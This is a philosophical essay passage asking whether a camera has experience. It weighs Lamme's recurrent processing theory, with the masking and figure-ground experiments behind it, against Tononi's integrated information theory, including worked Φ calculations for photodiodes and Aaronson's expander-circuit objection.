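When researchers credit a patient with experience that she does not put into words, they rely on some other response she makes, on the similarity of her brain to their own, and usually on the fact that she could once say what she experienced. Joe's left hand drew a hat, and his right hemisphere had helped him see the whole visual field before the operation. Owen's patient answered through the scanner and had been able to hold an ordinary conversation six months earlier. GR and SL could still describe what they saw on their good side, which gave the researchers something to compare with the patients' faint impressions.

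A camera produces many responses, and an engineer can also read any number that its processor computes along the way. But it has no brain like ours and no history of telling people what it experienced, and without these its responses are very weak evidence of experience. Joe's drawing is evidence of experience because it comes from a hemisphere much like the one that produces speech. If a camera recognized the word "Texas" and a printer drew a hat, we could explain the drawing without supposing any experience. Unless Phillips is right about every patient, blindsight shows that accurate responses can occur without experience even in a human brain.

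A camera's inability to report also differs from a patient's. Joe cannot describe what is on his left because surgeons cut the fibres that would have carried the information to his speech areas. If someone could rejoin them, he could presumably describe it. A camera has no such severed connection for engineers to repair.

The panpsychist can fairly reply that all this concerns how we find out about experience, not where it exists. The patients partly support her, because if the traditional reading of the split brain is right, or if Owen's patient was aware, then a failure to speak does not imply a lack of experience. But the patients give us no reason to think that a camera has experience. Owen and colleagues could interpret their patient's scans because they had also scanned healthy volunteers, who could say whether they had been imagining tennis. No camera can tell us whether it has experiences,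 so we have no similar baseline for interpreting other cameras.

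## Experiments that separate conscious from unconscious vision

Lamme builds his theory on cases that he thinks most people will agree on, rather than on split-brain patients, whose experience researchers still argue about. He borrows this method from zoology. A dolphin looks and swims like a fish, but zoologists decided what it is by comparing animals that everybody calls mammals, such as dogs and cows, with animals that everybody calls fish, such as sole and tuna. Mammals and fish differ in how they breathe and reproduce, and these differences explain much more than swimming does, including why most mammals live on land. Zoologists class the dolphin as a mammal because it breathes and reproduces like one.

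For vision, his clear positive case is a person who is awake, says that she sees a face and can describe it. His clear negative cases are dreamless sleep, anaesthesia, blindness from damage to the primary visual cortex (including blindsight), and pictures that experimenters have made invisible to an alert observer. He asks which visual functions are present in the positive case and missing from the negative ones. He hopes to apply the answer to disputed cases, such as split-brain patients, people in a vegetative state and animals. The same test can be tried on cameras, although he does not list them.

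Experimenters have several ways to make a picture invisible. In masking, they flash a target and then, a few hundredths of a second later, another picture, the mask. If the timing is right, people can only guess whether there was a target. In continuous flash suppression, one eye gets the target and the other a rapid stream of brightly coloured patches, which hide the target until it eventually becomes visible. In dichoptic masking, the two eyes get versions of one picture in opposite colours, and the picture disappears when the brain combines them.

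### Functions that survive without awareness

Categorization survives all of this. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular features, such as a vertical edge, upward movement or a face, and Lamme reports that most are as selective under anaesthesia as in an awake animal. A masked digit 7 speeds up or slows down a person's judgement of whether the next number is above or below 5, so her brain must have sorted the 7 by its value. Moutoussis and Zeki hid faces and houses by dichoptic masking and found that each kind still activated the brain regions specialized for it. Under flash suppression, a scene in which a cook takes a chessboard out of the oven becomes visible sooner than one in which he takes out a dish. (This last measure is a little shaky, because it depends on how readily a person says that she sees something.)

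A camera's face detector, much like a face-selective neuron, distinguishes faces from other things. If this sorting happens even when a person sees nothing, a camera's ability to do it is not evidence that the camera sees. Lamme, following Tononi, adds that someone who consciously sees a face takes in its colour, its expression and whose face it is all at once, whereas the first response of a face-selective neuron signals little more than "face".

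He therefore turns to functions in which parts of the image affect each other. For example, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Harris and colleagues showed two circles to both eyes and used flash suppression to hide the dark and light areas around them. The circles still looked different, although the participants could only guess which side of the hidden background was darker. In anaesthetized cats and monkeys, some neurons in the visual cortex also change their activity with apparent brightness. Interaction between neighbouring parts of an image is therefore not enough for conscious vision, so estimating a pixel's colour from the pixels around it does not give a camera conscious vision.

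Colour constancy, which keeps a banana looking yellow in blue morning light and at sunset, is harder to classify as conscious or unconscious. Blindsight patients lack it in the blind part of their visual field, but they keep some other long-range colour interactions there. Breitmeyer and colleagues used a whitish disc that looked closer to blue but was physically closer to green. The disc influenced people's next colour judgement as a blue disc would when they could see it, but as a green disc would when a mask hid it. This suggests that the brain processes wavelengths unconsciously and colours only consciously, though Lamme wants more direct experiments before concluding this.

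The results for the Kanizsa triangle conflict as well. The figure is three black discs, each missing a wedge, arranged so that people see a white triangle on top of them, with edges where the paper is blank. When Harris and colleagues hid the discs by flash suppression, participants could only guess which way the triangle pointed. Yet Wang and colleagues found that discs forming a triangle broke through the suppression sooner than discs that did not, as if the brain had already found the triangle. Marcel placed one corner of the figure in the blind field of two blindsight patients. They detected completed triangles about 80% of the time but could only guess the shape of the hidden piece.

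### Telling a figure from its background

Lamme finds a much clearer difference between conscious and unconscious vision in what he calls incremental grouping, where the brain combines the signals of many separate neurons into a figure. Some neurons respond to a combination of features from the start, such as a vertical edge moving left, because earlier neurons feed directly into them. These responses survive anaesthesia and masking, but incremental grouping does not.

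In Lamme's main experiments, monkeys looked at a screen full of short slanted lines. The lines in one square region slanted the other way, and only this difference made the square visible. The square was about four degrees wide, while a neuron in the primary visual cortex, or V1, responds to a patch about one degree across, roughly twice the width of the full moon. Lamme arranged the pictures so that a neuron's patch contained exactly the same lines whether it lay inside the square or in the background. For about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the neuron responded equally in both cases. Then it responded more strongly if the patch was in the square. Since the lines in the patch were the same, neurons that respond to the surrounding lines must have influenced its response.

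Under anaesthesia this extra response to the figure disappeared, while the neurons' preference for particular slants and directions did not change. Masking had a similar effect. The monkeys had to look towards a square on the left or right, which was followed by a mask of randomly placed squares. When the mask appeared within 50 milliseconds of the target, the monkeys did no better than chance and the figure signal was absent, although V1 neurons still responded strongly to the slant of the lines. As the delay grew, the figure signal returned and the monkeys soon made hardly any mistakes.

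Masking is a biased test, however. An interruption at 50 milliseconds disrupts a process that takes 100 milliseconds more than it disrupts one that has already finished, so slow functions would seem linked to consciousness regardless of what consciousness depends on. Lamme himself raises a version of this worry, asking whether grouping accompanies conscious vision only because it takes longer.

An experiment by Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) largely avoids the problem because it used no mask. They trained monkeys to look towards a textured figure if one was present and to keep their eyes still otherwise. On 20% of the trials there was no figure, which gave the animals a reason not to guess. The monkeys also kept still on about 8% of the trials with a figure. On these misses the figure signal was completely absent, although the monkeys were awake and the pictures were of the same kind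 as those they responded to.

A monkey that misses a figure may still have seen it. Its attention may have wandered, and later recordings found that V1 neurons were somewhat less active and less synchronized before a miss. A lapse in alertness could have weakened the figure signal and separately prevented the eye movement. Even so, comparing hits with misses in an awake animal suits Lamme's purpose better than comparing an awake animal with a drugged one.

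Lamme also looked for the source of the figure signal. Feedback fibres from higher areas carry signals at about 3.5 metres a second, so they would take under 6 milliseconds to cover the 20 millimetres of cortex that he thinks the signal has to cross. Horizontal fibres within V1 are about ten times slower and would take nearly 60. The signal's delay therefore does not by itself point to feedback. To test for feedback, Lamme and colleagues removed much of a monkey's visual cortex around V1 and its neighbour V2. Afterwards, V1 neurons still responded more strongly along the edges of the square, but the extra response to its interior was gone, so that part of the signal must have depended on feedback. Other groups switched off single higher areas by cooling or with drugs and had mixed results.

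Fahrenfort and colleagues (2012) made a similar comparison in people. They drew faces with differently slanted lines and showed one version to each eye. With some combinations of slants, the face remained visible when the brain fused the two images, and with others it vanished. The fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, distinguished faces from other pictures equally well in both cases. A program trained to recognize the brain's response to visible faces also recognized its response to invisible ones. But the exchange between the fusiform face area and earlier visual areas was strong only when people saw the face.

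The researchers had to infer that exchange from correlated activity in a scanner and synchronized rhythms in scalp recordings, so this evidence is less direct than the recordings from monkeys. It also has a simpler explanation, at least in part, because when the slants cancel, the fused image no longer contains a figure that stands out from its background. The missing figure signal may therefore be better evidence of how the brain fuses two images than of what experience requires.

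### Three marks of conscious vision, and the camera

Lamme derives three marks of conscious vision from these experiments and labels them STERP, SUPER and LEARN. STERP is extended recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between neurons over some distance and for some time. SUPER is the combination of modules. Consciousness is involved when no single specialized mechanism can represent what is there and several have to interact. LEARN is a change in the connections between neurons, so that a task that once needed consciousness can later run without it.

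Lamme argues that neurons in many visual areas represent a plain black line on white paper at different scales, and that only the combination of these representations gives the line its precise appearance. This is how he explains why, on this account, anyone sees the line, even though a few V1 neurons can detect it at once. He points out that lines are easier to mask than faces.

He does not check a camera for the marks, but anyone can do so with a typical camera of 2015. Its face detector scored one region of the picture after another, and no score changed how the camera processed the pixels. The camera did have another kind of loop. It could focus on the face it had detected, which made the next image sharper. But this loop ran through the lens, much as the reflex that narrows a person's pupils in bright light runs through the eye, and Lamme thinks that explaining a reflex does very little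 to explain consciousness.

The modules of such a camera worked in sequence and hardly interacted. One framed a face, another looked for a smile inside the frame, and a third released the shutter. If the first mistook a pattern of leaves for a face, the camera usually could not use the rest of the tree to correct the mistake. The camera also learned little, and after ten thousand pictures it detected faces by the same rules as when it was new. Some models let their owners register a face, which is a modest form of learning, so the camera's failure on this test is a matter of degree. The test is also the least secure of the three because, as Lamme acknowledges, people seem to learn some visual tasks from stimuli they are not aware of.

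A camera of that time therefore lacked extended recurrence and flexible combination, and had almost no learning. Lamme defines all three in terms of neural processing or neural representations. If being neural is part of the test, no camera could ever pass and the experiments would be irrelevant. Otherwise, an engineer could build a machine that passes. Lamme briefly wonders whether the same exchange of information would be without experience if it ran much faster, as in a supercomputer, or over a much smaller space, as in a microchip, but none of his experiments address this.

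### Could part of the brain have seen the masked face?

In all these experiments, researchers count a trial as unseen based on the subject's response, such as a person saying there was no face or a monkey keeping its eyes still. A visual mask might hide a face from a woman while her fusiform face area still responds to it. A panpsychist may agree that she did not see the face, but suggest that this part of her brain did and could not report it. If so, the experiments would show what makes an experience hers but leave open what makes something an experience at all.

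Lamme relies on masking because he thinks it rules out unreported experience. In a split-brain patient, the severed fibres could keep an experience from reaching speech. In neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space, a lack of attention could also prevent a report. In a masking experiment, the observer is awake, attends to the right place and is ready to press the button. Lamme can think of nothing that would keep her from reporting a sensation, so he concludes that an observer who reports nothing had no sensation.

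Lamme's answer is a good one to anyone who thinks the woman saw the face and failed to say so. But the panpsychist thinks a region of her brain might have had an experience of its own, and in that case there is no reason to expect her to press the button. Lamme's answer works only if any experience in a brain belongs to the one person who can report it. That is very plausible, but the experiments rest on this assumption and can't establish it.

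His answer has another weakness, even if each brain has only one subject. Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, describe three stages in his theory. First, a rapid sweep of signals runs forward through the cortex without any experience. Recurrent processing then starts in the visual areas, and experience starts with it. Finally, frontal and parietal areas join in, which makes a report possible. If a mask stops the recurrent processing, and report depends on the output of that processing, then the mask blocks a step between the forward sweep and the report. The woman would therefore say "no face" whether recurrence produced the experience or merely passed on an experience that was already there.

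Lamme can reply that masked pictures still affect high-level areas that help to withhold a response or weigh the evidence for pressing a button, so the mask does not simply cut those areas off. This makes it less likely that a lack of recurrence only prevents people from reporting an experience. It does not rule this out, because a signal can influence which of two buttons a person presses without giving them anything to describe.

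Wiens warns that observers may score at chance, and so appear to be guessing, just because the test had too few trials. Suppose the woman is right 55% of the time when she chooses between two answers. In a test of 100 trials, she would need 59 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. She would reach that score in only about one test in four, and in the others the experimenters might conclude that the mask had worked perfectly.

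None of this is a reason to believe that the fusiform face area sees anything. A split-brain patient's right hemisphere can draw a hat and match a picture to a word, but all we know about the fusiform face area on a masked trial is that it responds to faces and influences a few later processes. The panpsychist could also make the same suggestion whatever an experiment found, so a neuroscientist is right not to build on it. But the experiments don't rule it out, and that is all the panpsychist needs from them.

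### Letters that people saw but could not name

Lamme's own reasons for believing in experience that people do not report go back to an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed letters on a screen for a twentieth of a second. When there were twelve letters in three rows of four, people could name only four or five, although they felt that they had seen them all. Sperling then sounded a tone just after the letters disappeared, and its pitch indicated which row to name. People could now name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, about three letters must have been available from each row, or about nine in all. The advantage disappeared if the tone came about a second later.

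As Wiens reports, the philosopher Ned Block concludes from this task that people experience far more than they can report. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme later used eight rectangles instead of letters, and asked whether one of them had rotated when the array came back. People kept track of about four. When a pointer showed them which rectangle mattered, they kept track of most of the eight, even if the pointer appeared more than a second after the array had vanished. Lamme takes this as further evidence that people experience the whole array but have access to only a small part of it.

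Dehaene and other access theorists interpret the results differently. They think the tone draws attention to one row and makes its letters conscious, while the letters in the other rows never become conscious. People are still right that they saw letters everywhere, because one can see that a row contains letters without seeing which ones. Similarly, after glancing at a crowd, I know that I saw people even though I cannot name them.

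A camera would do perfectly at Sperling's task, because it stores all twelve letters and can print any row on request. The fact that nine letters were available to people is therefore not in itself evidence of experience. The experiment bears on experience only because people say that they saw the whole array. Block and Lamme thus rely on one vague report to argue that experience goes beyond what people can report in detail. People could also have named most of any row if they had heard the right tone, so the experiment does not show an experience that its subject could never report.

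According to Wiens, Lamme proposes replacing behaviour with recurrent processing as the final standard for experience. On this view, a patient whose visual cortex shows recurrent processing has the experience, whatever she says. But recurrent processing became a candidate because it correlated with what people and monkeys reported. If it can overrule their reports, it is hard to see what evidence could count against using it as the standard. Wiens makes much the same objection.

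### How closely recurrence goes with experience

In *A new low*, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch defends a revised version of Lamme's theory. Some of his best evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a magnetic pulse to stimulate or disturb a small area of cortex through the skull. A pulse over V5, an area specialized for motion, makes people see a small moving streak of light. Pascual-Leone and Walsh found that people did not see the streak if a second pulse suppressed V1 about 25 milliseconds later. Since V5 had already responded, V1 seems to matter here because signals return to it. Ro and colleagues made a masked target visible again by disturbing the early visual cortex 100 to 140 milliseconds after the mask. Kozuch acknowledges a rival explanation of masking, in which neurons inhibit their neighbours and loops play no part. Some pulses in other TMS studies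 may also have come early enough to disturb the forward sweep.

Conscious vision probably doesn't require V1 itself. A blindsight patient known as GY saw no moving streak when researchers stimulated V5 only on the damaged side of his brain, but he did see one when they stimulated it on both sides. Kozuch suggests that the two halves of V5 formed a loop with each other, and concludes that experience needs the right kind of loop, which V1 normally helps to form. This makes the theory consistent with GY's case but less specific. Requiring V1 would exclude every camera, but a theory that requires the right kind of loop, wherever it is, can't be applied to a machine until someone specifies that kind.

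Critics have also looked for recurrence without experience. In one study, masked words produced 19% as much activity as visible words in the higher visual areas outside V1, and 9% as much in the fusiform cortex. Kozuch argues that such a large drop suggests that no recurrent loops had formed. That is plausible, though low activity in a scanner does not show which direction the signals travelled.

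A harder case comes from experiments with verniers, pairs of vertical lines with the lower line slightly to the left or right of the upper one. Scharnowski and colleagues showed two verniers with opposite offsets, one straight after the other, for 30 milliseconds each. People saw a single vernier with a small offset. A TMS pulse 45 to 95 milliseconds after the start made the second vernier dominate what they saw, and a pulse between 95 and 370 milliseconds made the first one dominate. Michel and Doerig infer that the brain held separate representations of both verniers for more than a third of a second, long enough for recurrent processing, while the person experienced neither of them separately. Kozuch replies, as Scharnowski and colleagues had suggested, that the two verniers suppressed each other, so the brain never formed a stable representation of either. He may be right, but his version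 of the theory says only that recurrent loops must represent something "in the right way". Until somebody spells out what that means, a defender can use it to explain away almost any counterexample.

Lucia Melloni, in *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, a commentary on Lamme's paper, doubts that integration alone makes vision conscious. The brain also integrates a great deal unconsciously, for instance whenever many neurons converge on one that responds to faces. She thinks that conscious vision requires integration over long distances, and that neurons achieve this by firing in synchrony, whereas Lamme emphasizes feedback and horizontal connections. In her own experiments, people tried to recognize letters with no explicit outline, which they could see only by separating figure from background. After about 300 milliseconds, the brain's electrical response to letters they saw began to differ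 from its response to letters they missed. When they knew which letter to expect, the difference appeared earlier, after 200 milliseconds. Melloni thinks this challenges theories in which consciousness always comes late, and she counts Lamme's among them.

Lamme (2015), in *Predictive Coding Is Unconscious, so that Consciousness Happens Now*, answers that he never proposed a fixed time. He says experience begins as soon as recurrent processing does, which varies with the picture, the person and the occasion. In his monkeys, both the recurrent signals and the animals' responses came later when the picture was poor. He agrees that earlier experience shapes what people see, but thinks it does so unconsciously. His reply answers the point about timing but does not settle whether feedback or synchrony matters, which would matter for a machine whose parts were synchronized but sent no feedback.

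More recent work has not decided the matter. Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026), in *Consciousness in the Brain*, review the largest recent test, which a research consortium published in 2025. It used three methods to measure brain activity in 256 people and compared the predictions of Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory and Tononi's integrated information theory. The researchers did not consistently find the lasting connections among areas at the back of the brain that Tononi's theory predicts, and they found only part of the frontal activity that the workspace theory predicts. Defenders of the workspace theory dispute the verdict on their theory. According to *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, the data confirmed the predicted burst of activity 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

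That comparison did not test Lamme's recurrent processing theory, but the result on lasting connections may still bear on it. If a person keeps seeing a picture for as long as it stays on the screen, one would expect her visual areas to keep exchanging signals. Clear signs of a lasting exchange were hard to find, though the methods may have missed it.

### From human vision to any experience

Even if recurrent processing accompanies every visual experience a person has, it might be a consequence of experience or a preparation for it. The TMS and lesion studies make it more likely that recurrence is needed, at least in brains like ours. To show that a camera does not see, Lamme needs the much stronger claim that nothing can see without recurrence. At the end of his paper, he states the rule that wherever incremental grouping and segregation occur, there is conscious vision. This rule could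 show that something sees, but to rule out the camera he also needs the converse, that wherever there is conscious vision, incremental grouping and segregation occur.

Morales and Lau explain why neuroscience is unlikely to establish such a claim. The brain may have more than one mechanism that can sustain the same experience, so a person could lose one and keep the experience. Different species may also have evolved different mechanisms. If humans and octopuses both have experience, but their common ancestor had neither of their mechanisms for it, then neither mechanism is necessary for experience. They conclude that researchers can at best hope for claims restricted by phrases such as "in humans" or "in normal conditions". Such claims may not apply to a camera, which is much less like a human than an octopus is.

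The comparison with zoology has the same limit. Insects breathe through tubes that open along the sides of their bodies, but a zoologist who had studied only mammals and fish might conclude that breathing requires lungs or gills, and that beetles therefore do not breathe. Lamme's clear cases of both conscious and unconscious vision come from the brains of humans and other mammals. They suit questions about those brains, such as what a split-brain patient sees, but a camera is outside the range he sampled.

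Lamme's best argument for going beyond that range is that recurrent processing may explain why people see whole figures against a background and not a scatter of edges and colours. If the panpsychist's alternative explains nothing similar, that counts in Lamme's favour. But this explains how visual experience is organized, not why there is any experience. Lamme defers that second question at the start of his paper, and it is the one on which the panpsychist disagrees with him.

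The experiments therefore count more heavily against the claim that a camera sees than against the claim that it has some kind of experience. When a person sees a face against a wall, the parts of the face belong together in the experience and stand out from the wall. In people, that organization seems to depend on many neurons influencing each other over a tenth of a second or more. A panpsychist who says that the camera saw the face should be able to say what produced this organization in the camera. In one camera from 2015, the main candidate is a frame, which the camera stores as a few numbers for its position and size.

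## Measuring integration in a photodiode and a camera

In his integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi starts from features that he takes every experience to have and asks what a physical system would need to produce them. He applies the answer to neurons and silicon alike, whereas Lamme studied brains and then had to ask whether his findings applied to anything else. Tononi's answer includes a quantity, Φ (phi), which one can in principle calculate for a camera. He also used a photodiode and a camera to explain why Φ should matter.

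### One bit and a million bits

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, imagines a person facing a blank screen that turns on and off. She says "light" or "dark" each time, and a photodiode next to her beeps when the screen is on. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi explains the difference by the number of alternatives each rules out. Information in the standard sense is a reduction of uncertainty, and singling out one of N equally likely alternatives yields log₂ N bits. The photodiode has two states, so a beep yields log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The person could have seen any frame of any film, and each would have put her in a different state. Seeing a dark screen rules out all of those frames, whether or not she thinks of them, so on this account it gives her as much information as seeing a busy street would.

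If that were all, a camera would do very well. Tononi's idealized sensor chip has a million photodiodes, each either on or off, so it has 2^1,000,000 possible states and can enter a different one for every frame of every film. That is a million bits. What the chip lacks, according to Tononi, is integration. No photodiode affects any other, so the chip is really a million systems with two states each. If someone cut it into separate photodiodes, the camera would take the same pictures as before. Cutting up a brain has disastrous effects, and a person cannot experience the left half of her visual field independently of the right half, or colours independently of shapes. (Tononi adds that surgeons who cut the corpus callosum split the patient's experience in two, which Pinto and colleagues dispute.)

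The camera's blindness is a premise of this argument. In 2004, Tononi wrote that "nobody would believe that the camera is conscious". Balduzzi and Tononi later wrote only that few would argue that it is (*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, 2008) and that it is hard to imagine that the camera has vivid experiences (*Qualia*, 2009). Because Tononi built his theory around the camera's blindness, the theory cannot serve as independent evidence of it. But he does offer a reason for the blindness, and he states it precisely enough for others to apply it to different devices.

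Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, does not share the intuition behind the first thought experiment, that experience comes from ruling out alternatives. Mammalian brains, the conscious systems we know best, do distinguish a great many states, but Cerullo thinks this follows trivially from their job of representing information. Cerullo also argues that even if Tononi were right about the alternatives, integrated information would at most be necessary for experience, and might not be sufficient.

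### Calculating Φ for two elements

Φ measures how much a system as a whole determines about its own past, beyond what its parts determine separately. The 2008 version applies to a set of elements, each of which sets its next output by a fixed rule. The calculation starts by treating every possible previous state of the system as equally likely. The rules and the system's present state then eliminate some previous states and leave a new probability distribution, p, over the rest. The reduction in uncertainty is the system's effective information.

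To find out how much of this information is integrated, one divides the system into parts and works out what each part determines about its own past when its inputs from the other parts are random noise. Multiplying the parts' distributions together gives a second distribution, q, over the previous states s of the whole system. Then

Φ = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)],

for the division at which the system comes apart most easily. The search for that division includes a correction for the size and number of the parts, because cutting off a single element would otherwise nearly always look easiest.

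For example, suppose there are two elements, A and B, and A is now on and B is off. Each of the four possible previous states has a prior probability of 1/4.

If each element keeps its own state, then A must have been on and B off. The whole system's current state therefore determines its previous state completely, which is 2 bits of effective information. But A's current state alone is enough to determine that A was on, and B's is enough to determine that B was off. Both p and q give this previous state a probability of 1, so cutting the elements apart loses no information and Φ = log₂ (1/1) = 0.

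If each element copies the other, then A must have been off and B on, which is again 2 bits. This time, A's present state came from B, so once B's output is replaced with noise, A's present state gives no information about its previous one, and A was equally likely to have been on or off. The same holds for B. So q gives the actual previous state a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and Φ = log₂ (1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits.

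The second result agrees with Balduzzi and Tononi, who give 2 bits of effective information for a pair of elements that copy each other. They also note that when no element acts on itself, cutting a system into single elements removes all of its effective information, so both bits are integrated. Their example of a system with no integrated information is two such pairs with no connection between them. The four elements together generate 4 bits, but each pair generates 2 of them by itself, so the whole adds none.

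The photodiode in the 2009 paper has two elements, a sensor that responds to light and a detector that copies the sensor. If the detector is on, the sensor must have been on a moment earlier. This rules out two of the four possible previous states, which gives 1 bit of information. Cutting the connection between the sensor and the detector removes that bit.

| Two elements | Effective information of the whole | Information from the parts alone | Φ (2008) |
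|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own state | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| A detector copies a sensor | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The theory concerns what a system determines through interactions among its own elements, so it treats incoming light, like any outside input, as noise. If a photodiode were a single element driven by light, one could infer nothing about its past from its state, and it would generate no information in the theory's sense. The million bits in the thought experiment are therefore what an outside observer could read off the chip. Getting a million bits in the theory's sense requires dividing each photodiode into a sensor and a detector.

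### Experience in the parts of a chip

Balduzzi and Tononi calculated Φ for two of the camera's million photodiodes. Their 2009 paper gives the information generated by the pair as 2 bits in the text and 4 bits in the diagram's caption, but in either case the photodiodes generate all of it separately, so Φ is 0. Φ is also 0 for the full million. The chip is thus an aggregate with no experience of its own, made of photodiodes that have 1 bit each. In a 2008 manifesto for the theory, Tononi accepted that a binary photodiode is not completely unconscious and has exactly 1 bit of consciousness.

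A million photodiodes with 1 bit each would not see the picture, and it is doubtful that even one would see light. As the 2009 paper points out, a photodiode has no mechanism for telling white light from coloured light, or an evenly lit field from a bright shape. It also cannot distinguish light from heat, so intrinsically it might as well be a temperature sensor. For a person, "light" means something that is not dark, not red, not square and not a sound. The photodiode distinguishes only two states, and neither has anything visual about it. If being a photodiode feels like anything, it presumably feels the same as being an equally simple thermostat.

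Balduzzi and Tononi also modelled taking a picture. They connected three logic gates so that each turned on only if both of the others had been on. They then added three elements that each copied one gate, and compared these elements to photodiodes in a digital camera. In the state they chose, the gates integrate 3 bits. All six elements together integrate none, because the copies add nothing to what the gates already determine about the past. Photographing an integrated system therefore doesn't create a larger one that includes the camera. However, a single gate and its copy form an integrated pair with 1 bit. The 2008 rules allow systems to overlap in this way, so one pixel and the thing in front of it might count as a tiny subject of experience.

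Φ also depends on what we count as an element, which is harder to settle. Suppose a camera has a memory that copies its sensor. If we treat the sensor as one element with 2^1,000,000 possible outputs and the memory as another, the memory's present state fixes the sensor's previous state, and Φ is a million bits. If we follow the wiring instead, we find a million separate pairs, each a pixel and its copy, and Φ is 1 bit for each pair and 0 for the whole. Balduzzi and Tononi discuss a diagram with this structure and insist on the second description, because the large elements do not reflect how anything in the system interacts. They make the same point about an element that turns on only when all eight of its inputs are on. It appears to integrate 8 bits, but if an engineer builds it from two-input gates, everything passes through a bottleneck and only 1 bit remains. The final yes or no of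 a face detector is a similar bottleneck.

Even if we insist on using the elementary parts, we still have to decide how small they should be. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) argues that IIT's basic notions apply equally to particles, molecules, neurons and whole populations of people. Later versions of the theory select the scale at which integration is highest, but Moon and Pae object that two scales could tie. For the camera, the more immediate problem is that always taking the highest value would favour the description with two enormous elements. The theory therefore also needs a reason to exclude elements made up of unconnected pieces, as Balduzzi and Tononi wanted to do.

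### From one bit to none

In the 2004 version, Φ depended on the system's wiring, not its present state. To calculate it, one fed every possible output of A into B, measured how much B's response varied, and then did the same from B to A. Two elements that copy each other give 1 bit each way, or 2 in total. The later measure, which depends on the state, gives the same total for that pair, but its result for the three gates varies. They generate 3 bits when only the third is on, because only one previous state could have led to that, and 1 bit when all three are off, because four previous states could have.

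IIT's treatment of the photodiode changed in 2014, when Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published IIT 3.0. They based this version on axioms about experience. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* lists five: experience exists from its own perspective, has several components, differs from other possible experiences, forms a unity, and has definite contents and a definite scale in space and time. For each axiom, Tononi and his colleagues derived a requirement for physical systems. A system now needs integrated effects within itself as well as integrated causes, and researchers test its unity by cutting connections in one direction at a time.

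An ordinary photodiode fails that test. The sensor affects the detector, but the detector has no effect on the sensor. Because no connections run from detector to sensor, a cut in that direction changes nothing, so Φ is 0. The same reasoning applies to every feedforward network, in which signals only move forward. In 2008, Balduzzi and Tononi had found that such networks could reach high values of Φ, although inefficiently. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list them with heaps of sand among the things that have no experience. The 2014 version of the theory does include a minimal photodiode with some experience, but its two elements act on each other, whereas a pixel in a normal camera passes its charge to the readout circuit and gets nothing back from it.

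IIT 3.0 also ruled out overlapping subjects. If two candidate systems share an element, only the one with the higher Φ has experience. A photodiode with feedback would therefore lose its own experience if an engineer connected it to its neighbours so that the larger system had a higher Φ. Cerullo reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that a person could likewise lose consciousness at once if a tiny organism became part of her brain and the two together formed a more integrated system. He also sees the rule as an ad hoc way to avoid embarrassing results, such as a conscious United States.

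In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues published IIT 4.0, which replaced the measure again and changed what Φ refers to. It still requires a system to have integrated causes and effects within itself, so the answers for a chip of independent photodiodes and a one-way photodiode are the same as in 2014.

The chip scores 0 for integration in every version of the theory, but the theory's treatment of single photodiodes has changed. Since 2014 it has implied that a one-way photodiode has no experience. It might still imply some experience in smaller things inside the photodiode, where electrons and atoms act on each other, but there is no reason to expect that experience to correspond to the picture. In real chips, unlike Tononi's ideal one, charge from an overfull photodiode can spill into its neighbours, so the photodiodes interact slightly.

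For more complex systems, the result depends heavily on how one measures integration. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight elements and found that no two agreed consistently across all their analyses.

### Circuits that would be more conscious than a person

Scott Aaronson thinks the theory fails because it implies experience in devices that obviously have none. His 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes a circuit that takes a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at n points. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. With two coefficients, a and b, the outputs are a + b and a + 2b, so each output depends on both inputs. With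 longer lists too, however one divides the circuit in two, each part's outputs depend as strongly as possible on the other part's inputs. CD and DVD players use this kind of arithmetic, called Reed–Solomon coding, to correct errors.

Such a circuit is about as integrated as anything can be. When Aaronson tried to calculate its Φ, he found that every division tied for the weakest and that the definition did not say which one to use. He got round this by computing half of the outputs twice, which left a single weakest division and a value of

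Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

half of all the information the circuit holds. (He calls this an ironic hack, since he had made the circuit less integrated in order to give it a large Φ, and he suspects that the definition is fragile.) With n around 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. Yet all the circuit does is evaluate a polynomial.

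Aaronson argues that a network can be highly integrated with only about three wires per gate, if the wires are arranged so that every small group of gates leads to a larger group. Mathematicians call such a network an expander. This addresses a possible objection from defenders of IIT, that no physical gate has 10¹⁴ connections. He also proposes repeatedly feeding the circuit's outputs back in as inputs, because IIT 3.0 would give it an integration value of 0 if signals only moved forward.

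Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that, according to IIT, a large expander made of XOR gates, which turn on when exactly one of two inputs is on, would be conscious. He added that a simpler arrangement of the gates, a flat square grid, would be enough. Aaronson worked out that Φ grows roughly as √n for a grid of n gates, but stays below a fixed limit for gates in a single line.

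These growth rates are relevant to the camera because a sensor is already a square grid. A chip with a million independent photodiodes has a Φ of 0. If each pixel were also an XOR gate that took its inputs from its neighbours, Φ would be of the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000. The theory would then imply that the chip as a whole had experience, even though the wiring would not improve its pictures or its ability to find a face. Tononi thinks a grid would experience empty two-dimensional space, with its places, directions and distances, so the chip would not necessarily see the scene. He also thinks the relationships behind this experience hold whether the elements are on or off, so the chip would presumably experience space even with the lens cap on.

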